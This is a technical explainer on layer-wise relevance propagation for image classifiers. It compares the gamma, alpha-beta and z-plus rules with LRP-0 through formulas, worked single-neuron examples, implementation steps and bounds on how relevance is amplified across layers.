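# Gamma and alpha-beta rules in layer-wise relevance propagation: favoring positive contributions in lower layers

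## How relevance is passed back through a network layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network. It takes a score at the output, such as an image classifier's score for "cat", and divides it among the inputs, so that each pixel receives a share, called its relevance. The division runs backward one layer at a time, and a propagation rule determines how each layer splits what it receives. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, and researchers have since proposed many rules for it. Several common ones (the gamma, alpha-beta and z-plus rules) give more weight to inputs that raised a neuron's value than to inputs that lowered it, and practitioners use them mostly in the layers nearest the image. All of them are variations on one basic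 rule, LRP-0.

### Neurons, layers and heatmaps

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a collection of neurons. A neuron takes the numbers that the layer below produced, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. In image networks the function is often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. For a neuron $k$ whose inputs have the index $j$:

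$$z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}, \qquad z_k = \sum_j z_{jk} + b_k, \qquad a_k = \max(0, z_k)$$

The contribution of neuron $j$ to neuron $k$ is the product $z_{jk}$ of the activation of $j$ and the weight connecting them. It raises the sum at $k$ if positive and lowers it if negative. ReLU activations are never negative, so above the first layer of a ReLU network, the sign of a contribution is the sign of the weight.

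Most layers of a classical image network are convolutions. A neuron in a convolutional layer has connections only to a small patch of the layer below, and neurons at different positions share the same weights, so the layer tests for the same pattern everywhere in the image. A set of neurons that share weights in this way is a channel. A convolution is still a weighted sum, and everything about contributions carries over to it. Between convolutions there are usually max-pooling layers, which shrink the picture by keeping only the largest activation in each small window. At the top sits one neuron per class. Its raw value is the logit, and a final function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. LRP normally starts from the logit. (Some authors use "logit" for the logarithm of a probability ratio, which is a different quantity with a different map.)

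Lower layers, near the input, respond to edges and textures, while upper layers respond to larger, more specific things, such as parts of an object. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) used the z-plus rule to trace relevance through VGG-16, a standard image classifier with thirteen convolutional layers, on 200 photographs of cats and dogs. In the last convolutional layer, half of the relevance that ended on the animal's head went through 24 of the 512 channels in the median photograph. Three layers further down, half of it went through 65. The head and the body shared three of their ten leading channels. These figures come from LRP's own relevance scores, and no channels were switched off to test them, but they fit the usual picture of specialization toward the top.

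Applied to an image, LRP produces a heatmap the size of the input that shows each pixel's relevance as a color, usually red for positive and blue for negative. Bach and colleagues read positive relevance as evidence that the class is present and negative relevance as evidence against it. In one example, they computed relevance toward the class "6" for a handwritten 2. The lower part of the digit was strongly positive, since a 6 has strokes there too. The arc at the top was strongly negative and outweighed the rest, consistent with the network's negative score for "6".

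### The basic rule

LRP-0 splits a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. An input usually feeds many neurons in the layer above, and its own relevance is the sum of what it gets from all of them:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j} z_{jk}} R_k$$

The sum in the denominator includes the bias, treated as one more input with a fixed activation of 1, so it equals $z_k$.

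A toy network illustrates the rule. It has two inputs with values 2 and 1, three ReLU neurons (A, B and C), one output, and no biases.

- A has weights 1 and 1. Its contributions are 2 and 1, and its activation is 3.
- B has weights 1 and −1. Its contributions are 2 and −1, and its activation is 1.
- C has weights −1 and 1. Its sum is −1, so its activation is 0.

The output weights A by 2, B by −1 and C by 5, so the score to explain is 6 − 1 + 0 = 5. LRP-0 assigns a relevance of 6 to A, −1 to B and 0 to C. A passes two thirds of its relevance to the first input and one third to the second. B divides its −1 in the ratio of 2 to −1.

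| | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through A | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Through B | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Through C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relevance | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The second input gets +1 through B even though its contribution to B was negative. It lowered B, and B lowers the output, so the input raised the output through B. Signs multiply along a path in this way, and in a deep network a pixel's relevance is the sum over a huge number of such paths.

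Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged because it is split only at the weighted sums, as *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) describes. At a max-pooling unit, the input with the largest activation receives all the relevance. The whole procedure is fast. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) timed LRP on VGG-16 at about 204 explanations per second, compared with 2.4 for a method that covers one patch of the image at a time and reruns the network for each.

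### Conservation, and what the biases take

In the table, the relevances of the inputs add up to 5, the output score, and so do those of A, B and C. This property is called conservation, and it means that the relevance leaving a layer equals the relevance that entered it. Samek and colleagues compare it to Kirchhoff's law for electrical circuits, under which the current into a junction equals the current out of it.

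Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints, including conservation, that many different formulas can satisfy. They gave an example that distributes a neuron's relevance to its inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. This conserves the total, but it gives every input relevance of the same sign as the output, as if everything in the image supported the predicted class. They considered that unrealistic for many classification problems. A rule must therefore also specify how to treat the signs of contributions, and the disagreements about the gamma and alpha-beta rules are largely about that choice.

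Biases complicate the accounting. If a neuron has contributions of 2 and 1 and a bias of 1, its sum is 4, and under LRP-0 the inputs share only three quarters of its relevance. The last quarter belongs to the bias and goes no further down. With a bias of −1 the sum is 2, and the inputs together get one and a half times what the neuron had. In general the inputs get a fraction $1 - b_k/z_k$ of the neuron's relevance. Conservation then holds exactly only for someone who counts the biases as recipients alongside the pixels. (One can also spread the bias's part over the inputs, an option that Bach and colleagues mention.)

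Gibaru and Nyiri found that, across 200 photographs, LRP-0 assigned an average of 92% of VGG-16's logit to the biases. About half of the relevance in the pixel maps, by absolute size, was negative. The pixels' total relevance was therefore small because positive and negative values nearly canceled, not necessarily because each pixel had little.

When a neuron's contributions nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the shares grow without limit. Implementations therefore often add a small stabilizer, $\epsilon$, to the denominator, although this loses a little relevance. This variant is called the epsilon rule.

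### Why LRP-0 equals gradient times input

The gradient of a network's output lists, for each input, the rate at which the output changes as that input changes. An older and simpler way to explain a prediction is to multiply each input by its entry in the gradient. In the toy network, a small increase in the first input raises A and B by the same amount, so the output changes at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1. A small increase in the second input raises A and lowers B, so the rate is 2 + 1 = 3. Multiplying these rates by the input values, 2 and 1, gives 2 and 3, the same relevances as in the table.

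The match is general for networks of ReLU and max-pooling units. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, showed why, and the argument is short. Write the relevance of a neuron as its activation times some factor, $R_k = a_k c_k$. At the output the relevance is the output value itself, so the factor there is 1. One layer down, LRP-0 divides by the neuron's sum $z_k$, which for an active ReLU is the same number as its activation $a_k$. The two cancel:

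$$R_j = \sum_{k\ \text{active}} \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{a_k}\, a_k c_k = a_j \sum_{k\ \text{active}} w_{jk} c_k$$

An inactive neuron contributes nothing to the layers above, so it gets no relevance and drops out of the sum. The relevance of each lower neuron is again its activation times a factor. This factor is computed from the weights exactly as the chain rule computes a gradient, because a ReLU has a slope of 1 when active and 0 when inactive. The match also holds for max-pooling, where the gradient and the relevance both go entirely to the largest input. Repeating the step down to the pixels gives each pixel a relevance equal to its value times the gradient.

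Once we know which ReLUs are active for a given photograph and which input is largest in each pooling window, we can write the network as a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The gradient is the list of weights in that sum. A pixel's natural share of the output is its value times its weight, which is what LRP-0 assigns it. The constant is the biases' share. A ReLU network without biases has no constant, so gradient times input adds up exactly to the output, as *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) explains.

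The equality holds only when the denominator includes the bias. It also depends on the activation functions and fails for smooth ones. Within those limits, Gibaru and Nyiri proved it for networks of any layout, including those with connections that skip layers.

So using LRP-0 in every layer of such a network gives no more information than one ordinary gradient computation, and it has the same defects, especially noisy maps in deep networks. Any advantage LRP has over gradient times input in these networks must come from using a different rule in at least one layer.

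### Different rules in different layers

Practitioners usually apply different LRP rules in different layers, a setup called a composite. They typically use LRP-0 or the epsilon rule in the upper layers and a rule that favors positive contributions in the convolutional layers below. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a comparison of explanation methods for geoscience, describes a common form that uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers (where every neuron has a weight for every neuron below) and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones. It credits Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) with recommending this as best practice. The first layer, which takes pixels as input, often gets another rule because pixel values, unlike ReLU activations, can be negative after the usual preprocessing. *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware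 Relevance Propagation* (2026) combines all three kinds of rule. It uses the epsilon rule for the classifier on top, the gamma rule in convolutional layers 2 to 6, and in the first layer a rule based on the range of valid pixel values.

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) mentions another default for image networks besides composites, which is to use the alpha-beta rule in every hidden layer at the setting that drops negative contributions. This leaves no parameters to tune. Results for a rule used in every layer may not hold when the same rule is used only in the lower layers.

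### How researchers judge a heatmap

Researchers can only test heatmaps indirectly, because checking one against the right answer would require already knowing how the network reached its decision.

Faithfulness is how well a map's ranking of the inputs predicts how much removing them changes the output. Samek and colleagues describe a test that deletes pixels from most to least relevant and measures how fast the class score falls. Gibaru and Nyiri blur square patches in that order, then in reverse, and measure the area between the two resulting curves. A random map scores about zero on this measure.

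Localization is the share of the relevance that falls inside a hand-drawn outline or box around the object. A random map scores roughly the fraction of the image that the object covers, which was 58% in Gibaru and Nyiri's pet photographs. Localization is also a fair test only if the network relies on the object. One of the classifiers that Bach and colleagues examined seemed to recognize airplanes partly by the blue sky around them, so an accurate map of that classifier would score lower because it would assign some relevance to the sky.

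Class sensitivity is how much the map changes when one explains a different output class for the same image. A common measure is the rank correlation between the maps for the network's two highest-scoring classes. A value of 1 means the pixels rank in the same order in both maps.

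## The gamma, alpha-beta and z-plus formulas, worked through on one neuron

LRP-0 sends large relevances of both signs down from any neuron whose contributions nearly cancel. The gamma, alpha-beta and z-plus rules change the balance between the inputs that raised the neuron and the inputs that lowered it. The formulas here assume that activations are zero or positive, as they are above the first layer of a ReLU network. (Networks with negative activations need a modified rule, which a later section covers.)

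### The three formulas

The activations $a_j$, weights $w_{jk}$, contributions $z_{jk}$ and relevances $R_j$ and $R_k$ have the same meanings as in LRP-0. A superscript plus denotes the positive part of a number, $x^+ = \max(0, x)$, and a superscript minus denotes the negative part, $x^- = \min(0, x)$.

The gamma rule is LRP-0 with altered weights:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_j a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}\, R_k$$

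The user picks $\gamma$, which must be zero or more. The gamma rule multiplies each positive weight by $1 + \gamma$ and leaves negative weights unchanged. The denominator is the sum of the resulting contributions, so the shares of each neuron's relevance still sum to 1.

The alpha-beta rule handles the two signs separately:

$$R_j = \sum_k \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_j z_{jk}^+} - \beta\, \frac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_j z_{jk}^-} \right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,\quad \beta \ge 0$$

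Each fraction lies between 0 and 1. The left fraction divides $\alpha$ units of relevance among the inputs with positive contributions. The right fraction is positive because its numerator and denominator are both negative, so the minus sign before it assigns negative relevance to the inputs that lowered the neuron's value. Bach and colleagues proposed the rule as an alternative to the stabilizer $\epsilon$. Each denominator contains numbers of one sign only, so the terms cannot cancel, and no stabilizer absorbs relevance. The two weights also let the user set how much positive and negative evidence counts.

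The z-plus rule uses the positive contributions alone:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_j z_{jk}^+}\, R_k$$

This is the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) notes that Excitation Backprop, another explanation method for image networks, uses the same rule.

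The gamma rule runs between LRP-0 and z-plus. At $\gamma = 0$ the extra term vanishes and LRP-0 is left. For large $\gamma$, divide the top and bottom of the fraction by $\gamma$:

$$\frac{z_{jk}/\gamma + z_{jk}^+}{\sum_j \left(z_{jk}/\gamma + z_{jk}^+\right)} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_j z_{jk}^+} \qquad (\gamma \to \infty)$$

As $\gamma$ grows, the terms divided by $\gamma$ go to zero and the z-plus share remains, provided the neuron has at least one positive contribution. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) lists this limit as a known result.

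All three formulas treat the bias as one more input, as LRP-0 does. The gamma rule therefore enlarges a positive bias along with the positive weights. The alpha-beta rule counts a positive bias among the positive contributions and a negative bias among the negative ones, while z-plus gives a negative bias no relevance. In VGG-16, Gibaru and Nyiri found that the biases received an average of 16% of the logit under z-plus and 32% under a version of alpha2-beta1, compared with 92% under LRP-0.

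### One neuron under each rule

Our example is a neuron with no bias and four inputs, which contribute 5, 3, −4 and −2. Their sum is 2, so the neuron's activation is 2. We assume its relevance is also 2, as it would be if this neuron were the output.

With $\gamma = 0.25$, the positive contributions grow to 6.25 and 3.75 and the negative ones stay at −4 and −2, so the new sum is 4. The neuron's relevance is 2, so each input gets half of its altered contribution: 3.125, 1.875, −2 and −1. With alpha2-beta1, the inputs with positive contributions share 2 × 2 = 4 units of relevance in the ratio 5 to 3, and those with negative contributions share −2 units in the ratio 4 to 2.

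| Rule | Input contributing 5 | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing −4 | Input contributing −2 | Positive total | Negative total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 (gamma 0) | 5 | 3 | −4 | −2 | 8 | −6 |
| Gamma 0.25 | 3.125 | 1.875 | −2 | −1 | 5 | −3 |
| Gamma 1 | 2 | 1.2 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 3.2 | −1.2 |
| Z-plus (alpha1-beta0) | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Alpha2-beta1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.33 | −0.67 | 4 | −2 |

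Every row adds up to 2, so all the rules conserve relevance here. They also divide relevance in the same proportions among the positive contributions and among the negative ones. The input contributing 5 gets five thirds as much as the input contributing 3, and the input contributing −4 gets twice as much as the input contributing −2, unless both get zero. So at a single neuron the rules differ only in the total negative relevance, which determines the positive total through conservation.

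The signs in the table assume that the neuron's relevance is positive. If it were −2, every entry would change sign, and z-plus would assign negative relevance to the two inputs that raised the neuron. But z-plus never turns positive relevance into negative relevance, so applying it in every layer, starting from a positive output score, gives a map with no negative relevance.

The table also shows how these rules differ from gradient times input. In LRP-0 the denominator cancels the neuron's activation. The gamma rule adds $\gamma$ times the positive contributions to the denominator, so the cancellation leaves a factor, which is 2/4 in the example at $\gamma = 0.25$. This factor halves every LRP-0 relevance, and the positive ones are then multiplied by 1.25. For z-plus the factor is the neuron's sum divided by its positive contributions, here 2/8, which Gibaru and Nyiri interpret as the share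 of the excitatory input that survives the inhibition. The rules thus damp the signal passing down through a strongly inhibited neuron, whereas any active ReLU passes an ordinary gradient unchanged.

### Two sign conventions for beta

The literature writes the alpha-beta rule in two ways. Bach and colleagues originally put a plus sign between the two fractions and required $\alpha + \beta = 1$:

$$R_j = \sum_k \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_j z_{jk}^+} + \beta\, \frac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_j z_{jk}^-} \right) R_k, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

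Here the setting called alpha2-beta1 has $\beta = -1$. Much of the later literature moved the minus sign into the formula and required $\alpha - \beta = 1$, as do Samek, Arras and colleagues in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. Binder and colleagues replace alpha with $1 + \beta$. Gibaru and Nyiri still use the older form, as do Koenen and Wright (2023) in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, which describes an explanation toolbox for the R programming language.

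Alpha has the same value in both conventions, so a setting given by alpha alone is unambiguous, but beta can cause mistakes. Putting $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ into the formula with the plus sign would triple the relevance at every neuron and give positive relevance to the inputs that lowered its activation.

The plus-sign form also allows settings that the other form usually excludes. Bach and colleagues used $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$ as an illustration, which gives 0.625, 0.375, 0.667 and 0.333 on the example neuron. All four are positive, and the input that lowered the neuron most gets the largest share. Gibaru and Nyiri tested a rule of this type, in which alpha is the neuron's activation divided by the largest activation in its layer and beta is one minus alpha. Since both weights lie between 0 and 1, its maps have one sign throughout, as z-plus maps do. But a bright pixel in such a map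 may owe its relevance to inhibition, whereas z-plus gives an input no relevance from any neuron it lowers. From here on, beta is zero or positive and $\alpha - \beta = 1$.

### What alpha a given gamma amounts to

Because the rules share the proportions within each group, one can rewrite the gamma rule as an alpha-beta rule, one neuron at a time. Let $P$ be the sum of a neuron's positive contributions and $N$ the size of the sum of its negative ones, leaving the bias out for the moment. In the example $P = 8$ and $N = 6$. The denominator of the gamma rule is then $(1+\gamma)P - N$. An input with a positive contribution $z$ gets the share

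$$\frac{(1+\gamma)\,z}{(1+\gamma)P - N} = \underbrace{\frac{(1+\gamma)P}{(1+\gamma)P - N}}_{\alpha}\cdot\frac{z}{P}$$

and an input with a negative contribution $-z$ gets

$$\frac{-z}{(1+\gamma)P - N} = -\underbrace{\frac{N}{(1+\gamma)P - N}}_{\beta}\cdot\frac{z}{N}$$

These are the two terms of the alpha-beta rule, and the alpha and beta under the braces differ by 1. At $\gamma = 0$, alpha and beta become $P/(P-N)$ and $N/(P-N)$. Gibaru and Nyiri use these weights to express LRP-0 as an alpha-beta rule whose weights vary from neuron to neuron.

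In the other direction, one can ask which gamma reproduces a given alpha and beta at a given neuron. Dividing alpha by beta gives $\alpha/\beta = (1+\gamma)P/N$, and so

$$\gamma = \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{N}{P} - 1$$

On the example neuron, alpha2-beta1 corresponds to $\gamma = 2 \times 6/8 - 1 = 0.5$. This value turns the contributions into 7.5, 4.5, −4 and −2, which sum to 6. Each input gets a third of its altered contribution, giving 2.5, 1.5, −1.33 and −0.67, the same as in the last row of the table.

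The match holds only for neurons with this ratio of $N$ to $P$. Under the gamma rule, the equivalent beta increases with the inhibition the neuron received. The alpha-beta rule uses the same beta whether the neuron's inputs barely inhibited it or almost shut it off. The next table gives beta, the negative relevance a neuron sends down for each unit of relevance it receives.

| $N$ as a fraction of $P$ | LRP-0 | Gamma 0.25 | Gamma 1 | Alpha2-beta1 | Z-plus |
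|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 (the example) | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 3.17 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |

LRP-0 does badly in the bottom row, where a barely active neuron sends down 20 units of positive relevance and 19 of negative relevance for each unit it received. The next section covers how this amplification compounds over many layers. The gamma rule limits the amplification. Its beta approaches $1/\gamma$ as $N$ approaches $P$ but never exceeds it, so the limit is 4 for $\gamma = 0.25$ and 1 for $\gamma = 1$. With a gamma of 1 or more, an active neuron without a bias always sends down less negative relevance than it would under alpha2-beta1.

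The top row shows a less well-known case, in which $P$ is more than twice $N$ and alpha2-beta1 produces more negative relevance than LRP-0 does. Suppose the contributions are 5, 3 and −1, and the neuron's activation and relevance are both 7. LRP-0 gives 5, 3 and −1, while alpha2-beta1 gives 8.75, 5.25 and −7. The inhibiting input now has the second-largest relevance in absolute size, although removing it would only raise the activation from 7 to 8. The equivalent gamma is −0.75, which the gamma rule does not allow because it would shrink the positive weights to a quarter of their size. Describing alpha2-beta1 as a rule that favors positive contributions in general is therefore misleading, because it does so at heavily inhibited neurons but does the reverse at lightly inhibited ones.

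No single value of gamma corresponds to alpha2-beta1 across a layer, because the neurons in a layer differ in how much inhibition they receive. The gamma and alpha-beta rules match exactly only in the limit, where an unbounded gamma and alpha1-beta0 both give z-plus.

The derivation still holds for a neuron with a bias if $P$ and $N$ include it. Leaving the bias out can make the denominator zero. Suppose a neuron has positive contributions of 4, negative contributions of −5 and a bias of 2, so its sum is 1 and it is active. With $\gamma = 0.25$ and no bias in the formula, the denominator is 5 − 5 = 0 and the shares are infinite. With the bias included and enlarged like the other positive terms, the denominator is 5 + 2.5 − 5 = 2.5. Binder and colleagues write the rule without a bias term and warn that its divisor can come close to zero if gamma is too small. Their bounds for the rule therefore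 require a gamma above 1 that is also large enough to keep $N$ below $\sqrt{\gamma}\,P$ at every neuron with a positive contribution. An active ReLU neuron with its bias included needs no such condition, because enlarging the positive terms can only increase the sum, so the denominator is never smaller than the neuron's activation.

### When a neuron has no negative contributions

If none of a neuron's contributions is negative, the fraction for the negative side of the alpha-beta rule is zero divided by zero. Implementations drop the term, as Gibaru and Nyiri note. A small stabilizer in the denominator has the same effect, since zero divided by a tiny number is zero. The inputs that raised the neuron still get $\alpha$ units for each unit of relevance, but nothing subtracts the $\beta$ units, so under alpha2-beta1 the neuron passes down twice what it received.

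Gibaru and Nyiri describe a small network with an output of 6, in which one hidden neuron has relevance 12 and three inputs, one of them a bias, that contribute 2, 1 and 1. The usual implementation sends 24 units of relevance down from this neuron, and the relevance at the bottom of the network adds up to 18 instead of 6.

The repair is to normalize whichever group of contributions exists. A neuron with contributions of both signs follows the alpha-beta rule as usual. A neuron with only positive contributions divides its relevance in proportion to them, which is the z-plus rule, and one with only negative contributions divides it in proportion to those. In the example, the hidden neuron now splits its 12 units into 6, 3 and 3, and the relevance at the bottom adds up to 6 again.

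The opposite failure, in which a neuron has no positive contributions, is rarer in ReLU networks. A hidden neuron is active only if its sum is positive, which requires at least one positive contribution or a positive bias. Only an output neuron, which has no ReLU, can have a nonzero value without either. In that case, the unrepaired alpha2-beta1 rule would pass down the output's relevance with its sign reversed, and z-plus would pass down none.

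A convolutional neuron with hundreds of inputs presumably almost always has some negative contributions, but average pooling has none. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window with its mean, which is a weighted sum with equal positive weights, so some people treat it as an ordinary linear layer and apply the same rules to it. Without the repair, alpha2-beta1 would double the relevance at each of these layers. VGG-16 has five pooling layers, so treating them all this way would multiply the total relevance by 32.

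The gamma rule works without modification when all contributions are positive. The factor $1 + \gamma$ appears in every term of the numerator and denominator and cancels, leaving the z-plus shares. The formula for the equivalent alpha gives the same result, since alpha equals 1 when $N = 0$.

The repair restores conservation, but alpha2-beta1 still changes abruptly when a neuron gets its first negative contribution. If a neuron has contributions of 5 and 3, the repaired rule sends no negative relevance down. If a third input then contributes −0.01, that input alone gets −7.99, the neuron's entire relevance with the sign reversed. Under any gamma it would get between −0.01 and 0. Gibaru and Nyiri show this abrupt change in a variant of their small network with an output of 10. A slight change in one input switches on a hidden neuron that is the first to inhibit the output. Although that neuron's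 activation is close to zero, the relevances of the two inputs and the bias jump from 6, 2 and 2 to 22, −16 and 4 under repaired alpha2-beta1, while under z-plus they change smoothly.

### Coding the rules

The gamma rule is easy to program because it changes only the weights. Montavon (2016), in *Tutorial*, defines a function that alters the parameters of a layer,

$$\rho(w) = w + \gamma \max(0, w)$$

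and applies it to the weights and biases alike. The rule then takes four steps per layer. The table runs them on the example neuron with $\gamma = 0.25$, assuming input activations of 1, 3, 2 and 1 and weights of 5, 1, −2 and −2, which produce the contributions 5, 3, −4 and −2.

| Step | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass with altered weights | $z_k = \sum_j a_j\,\rho(w_{jk})$ | 6.25 + 3.75 − 4 − 2 = 4 |
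| Division | $s_k = R_k / z_k$ | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Backward pass with altered weights | $c_j = \sum_k \rho(w_{jk})\, s_k$ | 3.125, 0.625, −1, −1 |
| Multiplication by the activations | $R_j = a_j c_j$ | 3.125, 1.875, −2, −1 |

The activations come from an ordinary run of the unmodified network, so the prediction stays the same. The altered weights exist only in a temporary copy of the layer, which the program uses to compute the denominators and send the relevance back. A tiny constant in the forward step (Montavon uses one billionth) avoids division by zero at neurons with no input.

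Writing out the sums in the backward pass by hand would be tedious for a convolution, so Montavon's code uses the deep-learning library's automatic differentiation. It computes $\sum_k z_k s_k$, treating $s_k$ as a constant, and takes the gradient with respect to the activations $a_j$. This gradient is exactly $c_j$, because $z_k$ is a sum of the activations weighted by $\rho(w_{jk})$. The same code works for any layer that computes a weighted sum, and setting $\gamma$ to zero gives LRP-0.

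In his VGG-16 example, Montavon uses the separate rule for pixel values in the first of the thirteen convolutional layers, $\gamma = 0.25$ in the next six, the epsilon rule in the last six, and LRP-0 in the fully connected layers. In a small network for handwritten digits, he uses $\gamma = 0.1$. He also replaces each max-pooling layer with average pooling in the backward pass, so relevance spreads over the whole window in proportion to the activations instead of going entirely to the largest one. Two heatmaps labeled with the same gamma can therefore differ if the software treats pooling differently.

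Z-plus needs only a different alteration, $\rho(w) = \max(0, w)$. The alpha-beta rule takes more work because it has two denominators. The program makes one copy of the layer with only the positive weights and another with only the negative weights, runs the four steps on each, then multiplies the results by $\alpha$ and $-\beta$ and adds them. Any repair for neurons without negative contributions has to be made at this point. The extra pass adds some time. On a modest graphics card, Gibaru and Nyiri measured median times per image on VGG-16 of 0.11 seconds for LRP-0, 0.16 for z-plus and 0.26 for alpha2-beta1 with the repair.

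Software packages differ in where they put these steps. Koenen and Wright explain that innsight rebuilds the network from its own versions of each layer, so it can handle only the layer types they have written. Captum and zennit, two PyTorch packages, leave the network in place and override the gradient computation of the layers concerned, so layers that only rearrange numbers don't need to be converted.

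## The case for favoring positive contributions: less noise from the lower layers

The researchers who developed LRP, including Grégoire Montavon, Wojciech Samek, Alexander Binder, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Klaus-Robert Müller, recommend favoring positive contributions in the lower layers mainly because this makes the maps less noisy. On a deep image network, LRP-0 produces a grainy map with red and blue pixels mixed together across the whole picture. Much of this grain comes from neurons whose positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

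### How much relevance a neuron sends down

Take an active ReLU neuron without a bias, whose positive contributions sum to $P$ and whose negative ones sum to $-N$, with $P$ larger than $N$. For each unit of relevance the neuron has, LRP-0 sends down $P/(P-N)$ positive units and $N/(P-N)$ negative ones. Added up in absolute size, they give the neuron's amplification:

$$\frac{P+N}{P-N}$$

The amplification is 3 when $N$ is half of $P$ and 39 when $N$ is 95% of $P$. It grows without limit as $N$ approaches $P$.

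The gamma rule multiplies $P$ by $1+\gamma$, which gives

$$\frac{(1+\gamma)P+N}{(1+\gamma)P-N} \;<\; \frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}$$

The left side increases with $N$, and $N$ is always smaller than $P$, so setting $N = P$ gives the limit on the right. This limit is 9 for $\gamma = 0.25$ and 3 for $\gamma = 1$. At any neuron with contributions of both signs, alpha2-beta1 passes down two positive units and one negative unit for each unit of relevance received, so its amplification is exactly 3. The amplification under z-plus is 1.

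Although the amplification has no upper limit, the values in the map stay finite because the most amplified neurons have little relevance to begin with. LRP-0 still gives these neurons far too much influence. If a neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive factor $c$, as in the proof that LRP-0 equals gradient times input, then a neuron with activation $P-N$ sends down $(P+N)\,c$ in absolute size. For example, a neuron with positive contributions of 8 and no negative ones has an activation of 8 and sends down $8c$. Another neuron with the same factor and contributions of 8 and −7.99 has an activation of only 0.01, but it sends down $15.99c$, about twice as much. With $\gamma = 0.25$ this second neuron would send down about $0.09c$, and with z-plus $0.01c$.

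### How the amplification compounds

Each layer passes its relevance to the layer below, so the amplifications multiply. The table gives the maximum absolute relevance that can build up from one unit of relevance if every neuron along the way is an active ReLU neuron without a bias.

| Rule | One layer | Three layers | Six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| Gamma 0.25 | 9 | 729 | 531,441 |
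| Gamma 1 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| Alpha2-beta1 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| Z-plus | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Actual totals are lower, because relevances of opposite sign partly cancel when they meet at the same neuron. But after six layers, the ceiling for gamma 0.25 is too high to guarantee much. The practical gain depends on how large $N$ is relative to $P$ in typical neurons. If $N$ were three quarters of $P$ everywhere, the six-layer ceiling would be about 118,000 under LRP-0 and 4,100 under gamma 0.25. That is a large improvement, but the bounds alone don't establish that gamma 0.25 gives a clean map.

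Conservation keeps the signed total at 1 all the while. A layer with 100 units of absolute relevance therefore has 50.5 positive units and 49.5 negative ones, and the color of a pixel depends on small differences between large sums. Two neighboring pixels feed mostly the same neurons but through different weights, so one can easily turn out dark red and the other dark blue. Under z-plus, starting from a positive score, every term in those sums is zero or positive. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in shares between 0 and 1, and repeating this over many layers works much like repeated averaging, so neighboring pixels tend to get similar values. (The averaging can also erase the difference between one class and another, an objection that a later section takes up.)

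Binder and colleagues proved limits of this kind for whole networks. If the alpha-beta rule propagates one unit of relevance through $t$ layers, the positive relevances sum to at most $2^{t-1}(1+\beta)^t$, and the negative ones to at most $2^{t-1}\beta(1+\beta)^{t-1}$ in absolute value. For alpha2-beta1, the total absolute relevance is therefore at most $3 \cdot 4^{t-1}$, which is a looser bound than the $3^t$ from multiplying the amplifications (12 against 9 after two layers). For z-plus, the total stays between 0 and 1.

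The network's weights do not appear in these formulas. The corresponding upper limit for the gradient is the product of every layer's weight norm, a measure of the overall size of its weights, and it can become very large. Binder and colleagues liken the alpha-beta rule to gradient clipping, which caps gradients that grow too large. They also think the absence of the weights from the formulas explains why LRP maps change little when a network's weights are randomized, starting from the top layer. This insensitivity is less desirable, because LRP is supposed to explain what those weights do.

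They then checked how stable the maps are. For each of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled images, they made two sets of randomly altered copies, with either added noise or changed colors. They averaged the maps within each set and measured the distance between the two averages. With a noisy method, the averages still differ after many copies. With added noise on ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, the median distance for gradient times input was about 340 times that for z-plus and 52 times that for alpha2-beta1.

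Most of that gap may arise because the methods produce numbers of very different sizes. When Binder and colleagues rescaled every average map to the same overall length, the differences were much smaller. On ResNet-50, the distance for the squared gradient was 2.2 to 3.1 times that for z-plus, depending on the number of copies, and only 1.0 to 1.3 times that for alpha2-beta1. With changed colors and 25 copies, the squared gradient was slightly more stable than alpha2-beta1. Overall, z-plus had a clear advantage over the squared gradient and alpha2-beta1 had a slight one, which is the order expected from their amplifications of 1 and 3.

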